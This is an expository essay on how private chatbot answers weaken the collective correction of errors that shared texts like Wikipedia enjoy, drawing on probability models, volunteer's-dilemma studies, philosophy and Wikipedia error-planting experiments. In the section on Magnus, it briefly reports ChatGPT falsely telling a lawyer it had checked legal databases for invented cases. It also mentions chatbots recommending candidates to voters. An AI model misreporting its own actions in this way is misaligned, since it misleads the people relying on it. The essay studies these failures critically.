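# Private AI Answers and the Loss of Collective Error Correction

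## Shared texts, private answers and how errors get corrected

Collective error correction happens when the readers of a shared text fix its mistakes. Wikipedia articles and public code depend on it. Many people read the same text, a few of them know more than the author did on some point, and when one of them corrects a mistake, later readers get the better version. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude write a new reply for each person who asks, and normally nobody else reads it. As people take more of their questions to assistants, readers may do less of this checking for one another. How much less, and whether the companies behind the assistants do the same work by other means, are open questions that matter most where a wrong answer can do serious harm.

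### One wrong word, on a page and in a chat

People with rheumatoid arthritis take the drug methotrexate once a week, and some who took it every day by mistake have died. Suppose a public wiki page about the drug has "daily" where it should have "weekly". The error will remain unless someone notices it, someone reports it, someone fixes it, and the fix reaches later readers.

Most visitors to the page will not notice the wrong word, since they came to learn the dose and have nothing to compare it with. But one reader who knows the correct dose, perhaps a pharmacist or a patient who has taken the drug for years, is enough to get it fixed. On a wiki that reader can change the word directly, so noticing, reporting and fixing the error takes one person about a minute. Everyone who opens the page afterwards sees "weekly", but the correction does not reach people who read the page earlier or who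 read the sentence on sites that copied it. If the page has few readers, the error may stay for years because nobody who recognizes it visits.

Now suppose that a patient who has lost the leaflet asks a chatbot how often to take the tablets, and it wrongly answers "daily". Only the patient is in a position to notice the mistake, and the patient asked because they did not know the answer. They may still learn the right interval from the label on the box or from a doctor, and may then complain in the chat. The chatbot will probably apologize and correct itself, but this usually repairs only that one conversation. Pressing the thumbs-down button sends a signal to the provider, the company that runs the system and can change its behavior for all users, but the provider receives a great many such signals, many of them about tone or length. Readers cannot fix the error themselves. The provider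 has to work out why the reply was wrong and then retrain the model, add an instruction, or stop the system from drawing on a bad source.

The chatbot may have the advantage at the last step. If the provider removes the cause of the error, everyone who asks afterward benefits, possibly in every language, while the wiki edit corrects only one page. A provider with account records could also write to the people who were told the wrong dose, which a wiki can't do because it has no record of who read the page.

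### What "private" runs together

A private answer is one that an assistant produces for one user and that normally only this user sees, even if the provider stores a copy. Privacy in this sense combines several properties that can occur separately, and each affects a different step of correction. The number of people who see the same text limits how many could notice a mistake. How long the text lasts limits how long they have to notice it; a reader with a vague doubt can return to a lasting page the next day and check it against the leaflet. If the text has an address, a person who reports a mistake can point to the exact sentence, and a second person can check the complaint. Without an address, they have only somebody's recollection of what a chatbot wrote. Correction also depends on who may change the text.

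Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk launched in late 2025, is public and easy to link to, but readers could not edit it at launch. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta described a site of 855,279 articles with no human editors and no Talk pages (Wikipedia's public discussion pages for articles), only a suggestion box for notes to the chatbot. DiResta had worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online abuse and misinformation, and found a claim in the entry "Renée DiResta" that the group had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. DiResta called the claim a fabrication and flagged it, and the system corrected the entry about two weeks later. On Wikipedia, DiResta could have taken the complaint to human editors, presented counter-evidence and appealed their decision.

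This is only one case, and DiResta was unusually well placed to complain. Because the claim was public, she could read it, and she knew better than anyone that it was false. The problem was the delay between her report and the correction. If a chatbot had made the same claim in a reply to a stranger, she would most likely never have heard of it.

These properties define three kinds of answer. A *shared answer* is a single fixed text that anyone can view and that everyone who asks the same question receives. A *logged answer* is stored with its prompt, time and model version so that an authorized person can inspect it later. A *citable answer* has a permanent address and fixed wording, so others can open, quote and dispute it. An answer can be logged without being citable, as when a hospital keeps a chatbot's replies for its own inspectors. An *ephemeral answer*, by contrast, is one that other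 people cannot look up later and that may change if someone repeats the question.

| Text | Do others see the same words? | Does it last? | Can a reader point to it? | Who can change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia article | Yes | Yes, along with its earlier versions | Yes, to a particular version | Almost any reader, subject to other editors |
| Grokipedia article at launch | Yes | Until the system rewrites it | Yes, to the page | The provider's system; readers can only suggest |
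| AI Overview (the AI-written summary that Google places above its ordinary search results) | Not necessarily | It may differ at the next search | Only to the search, or by screenshot | Google |
| Chatbot reply | No | In the user's own history | By screenshot, or by a link if the user makes one | The provider, for future replies |
| Chatbot reply that a hospital logs | Authorized people do | As long as the hospital keeps it | Within the hospital | The provider, for future replies |

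This kind of privacy keeps answers from other users. Yesterday's chat can reappear on a user's other device because the provider kept a copy. The reply with the patient's wrong dose may therefore be in a database with hundreds of others containing the same mistake, where staff or software could in principle compare them. Storing replies is less than logging them in the sense above, which also requires a record of which model produced the reply and a person with the authority to open it.

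### Why two people get different answers

A language model writes a reply one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually picks one at random, favoring the likelier ones. Two people who type the same question at the same second can therefore get replies that differ from the fourth word on. Usually only the phrasing differs, but occasionally the substance does too, such as the dose given for a drug.

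Users also word their questions differently. "How often do I take methotrexate?" is neutral, while "Is it all right to take my methotrexate every morning?" presumes a daily dose, which a model may accept. Earlier turns in the conversation also affect the answer, because the model processes them together with the new question. If a user has just mentioned folic acid, which many methotrexate patients take on other days of the week, the model could confuse the two schedules. Many assistants also have a memory, a store of facts from past chats that the software adds to new ones. Providers present such tailoring as an improvement. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), presented a feature called Personal Intelligence that makes the Gemini app's responses "more customized and helpful", and announced that Google Search would build layouts and interactive visuals for individual questions.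 A *personalized answer* is one that depends on who asks, whether through wording, location, history or memory. An answer can be personalized without being private, or private without being personalized, as when two strangers each receive the same sentence in private.

Many assistants also search the web before they reply and work from the pages they find, which vary with the time, the place and the search terms the model writes. In *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, Schwartz (2026) reported that Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product at OpenAI, singled out health and finance as subjects on which ChatGPT searches the web to get information that is current and "quite factual". So in the subjects where errors do the most harm, the private reply often rests on public pages and can inherit their mistakes. Finally, providers replace models and rewrite their hidden instructions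 while keeping the product's name, so a reply from March may be impossible to reproduce in June. Outside auditors have measured how much users' results differ in practice, and their findings are mixed.

### Recurring errors, one-off errors and high stakes

A *recurring error* has one cause, in the model or its sources, and appears in many users' answers, perhaps in different words. If an assistant keeps retrieving the faulty wiki page, thousands of patients may read "daily", "every morning" or "one tablet a day". A *one-off error*, which an unlucky random draw can produce, appears in a single answer and does not return when someone asks the question again.

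Asking again is a weak test of whether a wrong answer was a chance error or a recurring fault. If a fault in the model puts the wrong dosing interval into one reply in a hundred, a user who gets that reply and repeats the question will almost certainly see "weekly" the next time and put the first reply down to chance. Yet if a million people ask, about ten thousand of them will get the wrong interval. Someone has to see many replies together to recognize the fault. The provider can do this with its stored chats, and outsiders can do it by sending the same question repeatedly.

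How much harm privacy does depends heavily on whether an error is one-off or recurring. A one-off error has no later readers to protect, so publishing the reply could at best let someone else catch the mistake in time to help one patient. A recurring error is much more like the wrong word on the wiki, because many people read it but somebody needs to correct it only once. But when the answers are private, each reader sees the error separately. A hundred of them may notice it, shrug and check the leaflet without any of them learning that the other ninety-nine noticed it too.

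A *high-stakes use* is one in which a wrong answer can seriously harm health, liberty, money, legal rights or the vote. This depends more on the use than on the subject. A wrong dosing interval for methotrexate is unlikely to hurt a student writing about the drug's history, but it could kill a patient who is about to take it. Other high-stakes uses include asking about the deadline for an appeal against deportation, asking a government office's chatbot whether one is entitled to a benefit, and using a chatbot for help with voting. On the day before the US midterm elections of November 2026, McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for the US public broadcaster NPR that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Speed matters in elections because a correction that arrives after the polls close doesn't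 help a voter who went to the wrong place, even if the provider then fixes the fault permanently.

### How many people ask

By Fry's account, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in early November 2026, 200 million more than two months before, and its search-like queries came to about a fifth of Google's volume. OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison, as Free Press Journal noted in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Fry counted only questions that triggered a web search, so the figure excludes those ChatGPT answers from the model alone. Pichai put Google's AI Overviews at more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026 and AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, at more than 1 billion. He did not say whether someone who scrolls past a summary counts as a user. The Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users by late October, according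 to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. These are the companies' own counts, and they can't be added together because they overlap and some are weekly while others are monthly.

Surveys give a better idea of what people ask for, at least in the United States. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center report *Americans and AI 2026*. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily. Good Morning America gave the exact share of users as 49 percent, up from 33 percent in 2024, though the rise is approximate because Pew changed its question in between. About 20 percent of adults used chatbots for medical advice and 13 percent for news. Six in ten said they read the AI summaries in search results, and another tenth were not sure.

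The most common purpose was searching for information, which the chart in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) puts at 42 percent of all US adults. Good Morning America reported this in June as 42 percent of chatbot users, which would make the share of all adults about half as large. A photo caption on McQue's article repeated the mistake in November. Anyone can catch it by comparing the articles with the chart, but two large news organizations still published it, which shows that public visibility makes correction possible without guaranteeing it.

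### The worry and the doubts

Carl Bergstrom, a biologist who studies misinformation, and the evolutionary biologist C. Brandon Ogbunu presented the broadest version of this worry in *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show*, an opinion piece published in Scientific American in about late 2024. They argued that text from language models is now so cheap to produce that there is no longer a reason to give two people the same article. They imagined a college football fan whose knowledge of the sport matches nobody else's, not even that of other fans of the same team. In politics, they argued, people with "no shared understanding of the world" could not make good decisions together. Eli Pariser had warned about personalized search results in 2011, but as DiResta noted, people in those filter bubbles still mostly shared the same facts. Bergstrom and Ogbunu were making a forecast, and they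 worried more about advertising and manipulation than about honest mistakes. The narrower worry about errors requires only that very many people ask, that each reads the reply alone, and that the pharmacist who would have caught "daily" never sees it. A recurring error can then harm thousands before anyone outside the provider suspects a pattern.

The loss may be smaller than it seems, for several reasons. Much of what people now ask a chatbot they used to ask a relative, or a doctor in private, and the public never checked those answers either. Public pages also fall well short of the ideal, as the fate of Pew's 42 percent suggests. If an assistant is right more often than the page it replaces, there is less to correct, and a provider that studies its stored chats can see patterns that no reader of a wiki could. Private answers also draw on shared texts, so correcting a text can correct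 the answers based on it. DiResta tested the answer engine on Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, and found that it cited almost nothing but a handful of right-leaning outlets. It still said that the 2020 election was not stolen, which DiResta explained by noting that the Fox News articles it drew on conceded this. DiResta advised companies that want accurate treatment there to get Fox to correct its stories. Users also report little harm. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, about three in ten adults said that chatbots help keep them informed, and 5 percent said that chatbots hurt. This survey evidence is weaker than it looks, because a patient who never found out about the wrong dose would not have reported harm either.

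## What theory predicts when many readers check one text

Basic probability can be used to compare a wrong word on a wiki with the same mistake in a chatbot's replies. Suppose that each reader of the methotrexate page has the same small chance, p, of noticing the wrong word and reporting it, that readers act independently, and that an editor corrects the page at the first report. The chance that none of n readers reports the error is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. On average, the first report comes after about 1/p readers.

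### Ten thousand readers

Suppose a web page says to take a weekly drug daily, and one reader in a thousand both knows the right dose and would report the error. If 10,000 people are going to read the page, the chance that none of them reports it is about 1 in 22,000. If the first report leads to a correction, on average about 1,000 people read "daily" and the other 9,000 read "weekly". Now suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 people the same wrong dose, each in a different wording. About ten of them notice and are safe, but nobody else hears about the error, and the other 9,990 believe the dose is daily.

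| People who read or ask | Chance that someone reports the shared page | People left with the wrong dose by one shared page | People left with the wrong dose by separate private answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 95 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 632 | 999 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | about 1,000 | 9,990 |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | about 1,000 | 999,000 |

When 100 readers share a page, an error harms about five fewer people than if each reader had received a private answer. Beyond a few thousand readers, the damage from the shared page stops growing, while the damage from private answers grows with every question.

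These figures are averages. Half the time, the first report arrives within about 700 readers, but one time in twenty it takes about 3,000 or more. The calculation also assumes that the error is corrected as soon as someone reports it. Grokipedia took about two weeks to correct its entry on DiResta, and in that time a page with 500 readers a day would misinform another 7,000 people. Using the same p for both cases probably overstates it for the chatbot, since people who ask a chatbot about a dose seldom know the answer already.

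Software testing offers some evidence that detection follows a curve of this shape. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, examined 11 studies in which users tried out a product or evaluators inspected it. The number of problems found rose with the number of people roughly as it would if each person had a constant chance of finding each problem. But those people were looking for faults, unlike a patient reading about a drug. The chance of finding a problem in one session also varied widely among the studies, so they don't provide a value of p to use here, and 0.001 is only an illustration.

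### Readers who miss the same thing

The formula's result approaches certainty as n grows because it is based on the assumption that each reader has an independent chance of catching the error. That assumption fails if readers miss an error for the same reason. If everyone who might check the dose learned it from a leaflet with the same misprint, adding readers does not make detection more likely. Suppose that one error in five is of this kind and that p is still 0.001 for the rest. The chance of detection then never rises above 80 percent, however many people read the page. The average number of people misinformed, out of 10,000, rises from about 1,000 to about 2,800, because all 10,000 are misinformed in the fifth of cases where every reader misses the error.

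In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, the philosopher of science Helen Longino described the same weakness in scientific communities. A community whose members criticize each other's work well can stop one member's odd assumption from spreading, but an assumption they all share escapes criticism. It may even gain strength, because it appears to have survived scrutiny. Her remedy is criticism from outside the community, though she concedes that the outsiders who could provide it may be too far away in space or time.

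A blind spot like this also harms private answers, so it reduces the advantage of sharing but doesn't reverse it. The problem could get worse if readers checked public pages by asking a chatbot. If ten thousand careful readers all consulted the same assistant, together they would be little more likely than one reader to catch a mistake it makes consistently.

### Leaving the report to someone else

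Because p combines noticing with reporting, it also falls when people who notice an error leave the report to others. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, give the example of a driver who passes a broken traffic signal and wonders whether to phone the authorities, knowing that many other commuters face the same choice. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, models this kind of situation as a game. Each of m people who have noticed an error can report it at a cost c, and a single report gives each of them a benefit b, which is larger than c. You would report the error if you were sure that nobody else would, but not if you were sure that somebody else would.

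The group could choose one person to report, but Diekmann (1993) observed that people usually can't arrange this without some way to coordinate. If they can't, and all behave alike, each stays silent with some probability q. At equilibrium, reporting and silence must have the same expected payoff, since otherwise everyone would choose the better one. Reporting always yields b − c. Silence yields b unless the other m − 1 people are also silent, so its expected payoff is b(1 − q^(m−1)). Setting the two equal gives q^(m−1) = c/b, so q = (c/b)^(1/(m−1)).

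If the effort of reporting an error is a tenth of the benefit of correcting it, theory predicts that two people who notice the error will each report it 90 percent of the time, and both will stay silent 1 percent of the time. Among ten people, each reports about 23 percent of the time, and the chance that nobody does is nearly 8 percent. Among a hundred, each reports about 2 percent of the time, and the chance that nobody does is close to 10 percent, the limit it approaches as the group grows. A large group is therefore more likely than a pair to leave the error unreported, and adding readers never makes a report certain.

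Real groups mostly do better than the theory predicts. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but that groups with no volunteer at all became rarer as size increased. The researchers explain this by randomness in people's choices, which makes a large group more likely to include at least one volunteer. Bergstrom and colleagues looked for people who want to be the one who helps. They put subjects in groups of two to eight and gave ten dollars to all but one member. Anyone with the money could then give up a small sum so that the unlucky member got nearly as much. Between 15 and 36 percent volunteered as soon as they could, depending on the cost and on whether the group would learn who had paid. Even at 15 percent, thirty people who notice an error will include at least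 one such person about 99 times in 100.

Recognition mattered in that experiment. When helping cost one dollar, naming the donor raised the share of eager volunteers from 22 to 36 percent. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2022), in *Willingness to Volunteer Among Remote Workers Is Insensitive to the Team Size*, also found a concern for appearances. They hired more than 2,000 people on a German online job platform to rate user comments, then asked each to do a second round unpaid. If at least one member of a team agreed, the whole team got a bonus of 90 euro cents. Between 51 and 55 percent agreed, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Workers who expected others to volunteer were more willing to do so themselves, which the researchers attributed to not wanting to look selfish to the employer or to themselves. Wikipedia records each edit in a public history under a name or alias, but a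 complaint about a chatbot's reply earns its sender no credit from other users, so the results from teams and named donors may overstate how willing people are to complain.

Readers of a wiki page have another advantage over the players in Diekmann's game, who all choose at once. The readers arrive one after another, so anyone who still sees "daily" on the page knows that nobody has fixed it yet. A chatbot user can't tell whether others have already complained about the same error.

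People may also contribute more when they have a larger audience. Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, studied Chinese Wikipedia after a block cut off some of its users. The remaining contributors cut their contributions by 42.8 percent on average, though they should have done more if each person tended to leave the work to others. Zhang and Zhu attribute the drop to the loss of part of the audience that made contributing worthwhile. If people move from public pages to private answers, the pages could lose some of their editors' effort as well as casual readers.

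### Pooling reports from private answers

So far we have assumed that no provider corrects the private answers. Suppose now that the wrong answers about methotrexate are a recurring error, and that the provider collects complaints and removes the cause after k of them. On average, k complaints require about k/p wrong answers. If one complaint were enough, the provider would fix the error after about 1,000 wrong answers, matching the wiki. But the provider may need more, because users also complain about correct answers, and a person or program has to recognize that differently worded complaints concern the same fault. If k is 50, about 50,000 people receive the wrong dose before the fix.

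That is fifty times the damage done by the well-read wiki page. Yet many people who ask a chatbot would otherwise have read something much more obscure, such as a clinic's handout or an old forum post. Suppose ten million people need the dosing interval and are spread over 100,000 such pages, with 100 readers each, and every page has the mistake. Nearly all the pages stay uncorrected, and about 9.5 million people get the wrong interval. If the same ten million ask one assistant with the same mistake, 50,000 get the wrong interval. The assistant still misleads fewer people on average if only one page in ten is wrong and the assistant has a one-in-ten chance of making the mistake, although in that case either 50,000 of its users are misled or none are.

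Let A be the number of people to whom the assistant would give the wrong answer if nobody fixed it. Pooling leaves a smaller share of people misinformed than a page with n readers does when A/k is greater than roughly n/(1 − (1 − p)^n). With k at 50, the assistant needs an audience of about 52,000 to do better than a page with 100 readers, and 500,000 to do better than one with 10,000. For an assistant as widely used as ChatGPT, a question about a common drug may well reach both audience sizes, while one about a rare disease or a single town's polling place may reach neither.

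This depends on people complaining. If only one wrong answer in 100,000 leads to a usable complaint, it takes five million wrong answers to produce fifty complaints. Half of the ten million people would then be told the wrong dose before anything changes.

Pooling readers' checks does not help with one-off errors, because no later reader will see them. Many complaints about such errors might together persuade the provider to build a more reliable model, but that remedy is slower and much less direct.

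Showing everyone the same answer would help more. Suppose that random errors make one reply in a hundred wrong and that 10,000 people ask the same question. Separate replies would misinform about 100 of them. If the provider instead generates one reply and shows it to everyone, there is a 1 percent chance that it is wrong, and in that case about 1,000 people read it before someone reports it. The average number of people misinformed falls from 100 to 10, but all of the harm occurs in the 1 percent of cases where the shared reply misinforms about 1,000 people.

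### Mill and Longino on open criticism

Some philosophers go further than this arithmetic and hold that a belief is not well founded until other people have had the chance to criticize it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, Charles Sanders Peirce and Karl Popper. Peirce thought truth was attainable, but only by a community of inquirers. Popper saw criticism as a way to eliminate false theories, while Mill expected it to improve the surviving ideas as well.

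In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill asked why sensible opinions prevail as often as they do, when ninety-nine people in a hundred can't judge a question whose answer is not self-evident. His answer was that people can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. He thought experience alone was not enough, because people usually have to discuss facts to work out what they mean. He concluded that even our best-supported beliefs have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". He distinguished between presuming an opinion is true because no one has refuted it, despite every opportunity to do so, and assuming it is true in order to prevent anyone from contesting it.

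Under the detection model, a page becomes less likely to contain an error as more people read it without reporting one. Suppose that one medical page in ten starts out with a serious error and that p is 0.001. If 3,000 people have read a page and none has reported anything, the chance that it contains such an error has dropped from 10 percent to about half a percent. A chatbot's new reply has had no earlier readers, so its estimated chance of error stays at the starting value unless the user knows something about how often that assistant is right.

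Mill argued against suppression, whether by law or by the pressure of opinion. His argument does not condemn private chatbot answers, because a patient who gets one remains free to doubt it, look it up and complain in public. But Mill also held that we can rely on someone's judgment only if the means of correcting it are always within reach, and a private answer leaves those means to one person, who may know nothing of the subject.

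Longino argued that evidence never settles by itself which theory is right, because scientists need background assumptions to connect the two. In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), she set four conditions under which criticism can expose bad assumptions. A community needs recognized public places for criticism. Its beliefs must change over time in response to that criticism. It needs public standards that critics can both appeal to and criticize. And it needs equality of intellectual authority, so that agreement doesn't come from power or from shutting people out. She later called this equality "tempered", and had said from the start that it doesn't give untrained people the same authority as experts on every matter.

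Wikipedia's Talk pages, published policies and open editing fit these conditions fairly well, at least in principle. A chat fits them badly, because the only place for criticism is a conversation that no other user sees. The provider may respond later, but it alone decides which complaints count. A thumbs-down also gives no reason, so even with perfect pooling the provider would know how many people objected but not why. The missing reasons hardly matter for a dosing interval, which anyone can check against the label. They matter more when the question is whether a benefit rule covers someone's case, because the answer rests on an assumption that a critic would have to name. Longino was writing about communities that produce scientific theories, and her conditions are stricter than checking a simple fact requires.

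### Magnus on whether to believe a chatbot

P. D. Magnus, a philosopher at the University at Albany, asked in *On trusting chatbots* (2025) whether someone should ever believe a chatbot's answer without checking elsewhere. Magnus argued that a measured accuracy rate would not settle the question, because accuracy varies with the chatbot, the topic and the wording, and because companies keep changing their systems. When a chatbot stops giving an answer that drew public ridicule, it may have improved, or engineers may only have blocked that one answer. In the pooling model, k complaints might therefore lead to a patch for the reported wording without fixing the cause of the error.

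*On Trusting Wikipedia* (Magnus, 2009) goes through five methods that people use to judge claims online. Magnus had also planted false claims in Wikipedia to see how many its editors would catch.

Believing a claim on *authority* means believing it because its source has a good record. Magnus argued that a chatbot can't have authority because it has learned how people write about the world and has no independent contact with the world. A language model trained on everything people say about chess would sometimes play well, sometimes make illegal moves and sometimes produce a story about Bobby Fischer. Magnus considered an objection from an experiment in which a language model trained on records of the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replied that this model was trained only on Othello games, whereas in a chatbot any such representation competes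 with everything else people have written. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers for citing nonexistent court decisions that ChatGPT had generated. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and got the answer that it had checked legal databases, which it had no means of doing.

*Plausible style* is a useful test of human authors because people who learn to write like physicists usually learn some physics too, but chatbots produce the style whether or not the content is right. Checking for *plausible content* still lets readers reject absurd claims. For example, ChatGPT told Magnus that the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which anyone can reject from the name alone. But in Magnus's view, sounding reasonable is no reason to believe a chatbot's claim, because a chatbot doesn't distinguish what it asserts from what it guesses.

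*Calibration* means testing a source on what one already knows and, if it does well, trusting it on the rest. When asked about the same thesis without any lead-in, ChatGPT answered that it had no information. When asked first about a related and much-discussed argument, it described that argument fairly well and then described the thesis wrongly. A user who knew only the related argument would have trusted the wrong description. *Sampling* means believing what several sources agree on, but asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, adds little. Magnus wondered why a user who was going to consult traditional sources as well would consult the chatbot at all.

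All five methods are also harder to apply to Wikipedia, as Magnus argued in 2009, but people came to rely on it anyway. Magnus credited this partly to Wikipedia's explicit policies, which it changed to make misinformation harder to insert, and could not see what the equivalent would be for a chatbot. None of the five methods takes into account that other people have read the same text. Wikipedia readers, unlike chatbot users, could rely on that even when the methods failed.

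The thesis example worked on ChatGPT 3.5 throughout 2023, when the chatbot answered from the model alone. Magnus wrote that real citation requires consulting sources, by ordinary database queries if necessary, and assistants that search the web now do something similar. Users can therefore rely on authority again, though indirectly. If a reply about methotrexate links to a national drug regulator, the user can trust the regulator rather than the chatbot, provided that the page exists and contains what the reply attributes to it. The two lawyers could have caught the invented cases by following links. Links also help users judge whether content is plausible, because they can check whether the source asserted the point or only speculated. Sampling improves if the links show that two assistants relied on different pages, and if both relied on the same page, the user can at least see that.

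Links help less with calibration, since an assistant may draw on an excellent source for one question and a poor one for the next. They may make style a worse guide, because a row of links makes a reply look well researched whether or not the linked pages support it. For a reader who doesn't open them, they are just another misleading sign of expertise. So Magnus's argument fails for users who open the sources but holds up rather well for those who don't. Magnus expected many users not to check, because people turn to a chatbot when they want a quick answer.

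Even if today's assistants are reliable enough to believe without checking, doing so could still harm other people. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) grants that language models pass on information reliably, but notes that people had already established the grounds for it. Hila argues that if people take correct results without learning the reasons, fewer of them will be able to judge such claims. No measurements support this prediction. In the detection model, such a decline would lower p, and if p halved, a popular page would misinform about 2,000 people before the first report, up from 1,000.

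Retrieval could do more damage to the page than that. Suppose 10,000 people need the dose, and nine in ten get it from an assistant that copies the faulty wiki page and cites it every time. Those people don't open the page or tell anyone about mistakes. Only 1,000 people now see the page, so the chance that anyone reports the error to an editor falls from near certainty to 63 percent. On average, about 6,300 of the 10,000 get the wrong dose, compared with 1,000 when everyone reads the wiki.

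## Wikipedia experiments and edit histories

In the detection model, readers correct the errors. Wikipedia is a good place to test this because its public edit history preserves every version of every article. Some researchers have planted false claims in articles and timed their removal. Others have searched the stored versions to find how long damage lasted and how many people saw it. The results fit the model rather poorly. Volunteers who watch recent changes remove many errors within hours, but an error they miss can remain for years, even in a widely read article.

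### Planted errors and the trail behind them

In August 2004 Alexander Halavais, who taught at the State University of New York at Buffalo, made 13 false changes to 13 Wikipedia articles. He liked an idea from a writer at the technology site Techdirt, who had dared a journalist who disparaged Wikipedia to try something similar. According to CommerceNet, his changes ranged from obvious to subtle, and he planned to wait a couple of weeks and then fix any that nobody had caught. Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006) gives two of the subtler ones, that Disney's *The Rescuers Down Under* had won an Oscar for editing and that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years. Volunteers removed all 13 changes within three hours.

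The discovery of a single error may explain most of the thirteen corrections made within three hours. Wikipedia lists on a single page all the changes made from an account or network address. An editor who finds that the Oscar claim is false can open that list and undo the other twelve changes in a few minutes, without knowing anything about Douglass. In Silicon Valley Watcher's *A reader writes internet research ethics org appoints a Wikipedia vandal*, a reader argued that the errors might have lasted much longer if Halavais had masked his address.

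Magnus tried to get around this problem in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008). In November and December 2007, he inserted small falsehoods into articles on philosophers, in a way meant to make it hard to trace one to another. His published list, *Fibs in the Wikipedia*, has 36 claims in 35 articles. Within 48 hours, editors removed 15 of the claims (42 percent), marked three more as doubtful, and left the other 18 alone.

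Magnus's edit trail still helped editors find his claims. One editor undid a claim that Carl Hempel whittled during department talks, then undid the next two Magnus had entered, on Montaigne and Aquinas. Another removed a story about John Stuart Mill's mistresses nine minutes after it went up, and also removed one about Kierkegaard and a wild dog. An hour and a half later, Magnus added a claim that Mill had an affair with a chambermaid. The same editor removed it and posted a "final warning". At least six of the 15 removals came from someone who had already caught Magnus once. Without those six, editors found 9 of 30 claims, or 30 percent. For all 36 claims, the sample is small enough that the true removal rate could be anywhere from about 27 to 58 percent.

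The editors often did not need to know that a claim was false to remove it, whereas in the methotrexate example a correction had to wait for a reader who knew the right dose. Wikipedia's rules put the burden of supporting a claim on whoever adds it, so an editor who has never read Foucault can reject a sentence about him. One editor deleted a nickname that Heidegger's colleagues had supposedly given him, calling it "undue weight to trivial assertion". Another removed the claim about Foucault's paintings and sent a scripted warning about adding material without a reliable source. But the editors applied these rules unevenly. False claims about Bertrand Russell's volume of poems under the name Christian Bellows and the Vienna Circle's card game, Whistenschaft, both survived.

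Magnus repeated the study in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (2023) and got what he called "surprisingly similar results", although the site and its community had changed. In a blog post about the repeat, *It took me years to write it*, he remarked that the old panic about Wikipedia had mostly faded without anyone resolving it. The similar results support his remark to some extent, since people now trust Wikipedia much more than they did in 2008 but its response to small falsehoods seems to have changed little.

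### The first day and the months after it

Editors removed 15 claims in the first experiment, 14 of them within eight hours. They removed the last one after 21 hours and none in the remaining 27 hours. If each new reader had the same chance of catching a claim, removals should have slowed only as fewer claims were left. Instead, they nearly stopped while half the claims were still in place.

A later and much longer experiment suggests that waiting would not have helped much. In early 2015, Gregory Kohs, a former Wikipedia editor who had become a critic of the site, inserted outlandish errors into about 30 articles. He wrote that pain from inflammation comes from the body's release of rhyolite, a volcanic rock, and that students in three-piece suits lead hiking tours of the Galapagos. According to Kohs, whom Durusau (2015) quotes in *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist*,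 the false information lasted for weeks or months in 63 percent of the 30 articles. A Washington Post article, reprinted as IOL's *Hoax lasts 9 years 9 months 3 days*, instead gave 31 articles and reported that editors had not found half the errors after more than two months.

These figures probably measure different things. Sixty-three percent of 30 is 19 errors that lasted at least a few weeks, while half of 31 is 15 or 16 errors that nobody had found by the end. Both can be true if editors caught three or four of the errors late. The extra article makes little difference.

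About half of Magnus's claims were untouched after two days, and about half of Kohs's errors were undetected after two months. The two men planted different kinds of falsehood in different kinds of article, and the close match is partly luck. But both results suggest that Wikipedia's editors either catch a new error early or may not catch it for a very long time.

Much larger samples are available for hoax articles, which describe people, places or events that never existed. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, collected 21,218 that editors had flagged and deleted. Since November 2007, trusted volunteers have checked each new article in a process called new-page patrol. They reach 80 percent within an hour and 95 percent within a day. Of the hoaxes eventually discovered, editors flagged 90 percent within an hour of this check, 92 percent within a day, 94 percent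 within a week and 96 percent within a month. One percent lasted more than a year.

A hoax had only an 8 percent chance of surviving its first day, but one that did had a 90 percent chance of surviving the next, a 50 percent chance of lasting another month, and an 18 percent chance of lasting another year. This is partly because patrollers move on to newer pages and partly because the surviving hoaxes are better made. Kumar and colleagues found that successful hoaxes were nearly twice as long as legitimate articles. They also showed people pairs of articles, one hoax and one real, and asked them to pick the hoax without searching the web or following links. People were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and tended to believe whichever article was well formatted. A computer program that also used how often other Wikipedia articles mentioned the subject and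 what else the creator had edited was right on 86 percent of the same pairs. Editors can look up both in Wikipedia's public records, but someone who reads only the article doesn't see them.

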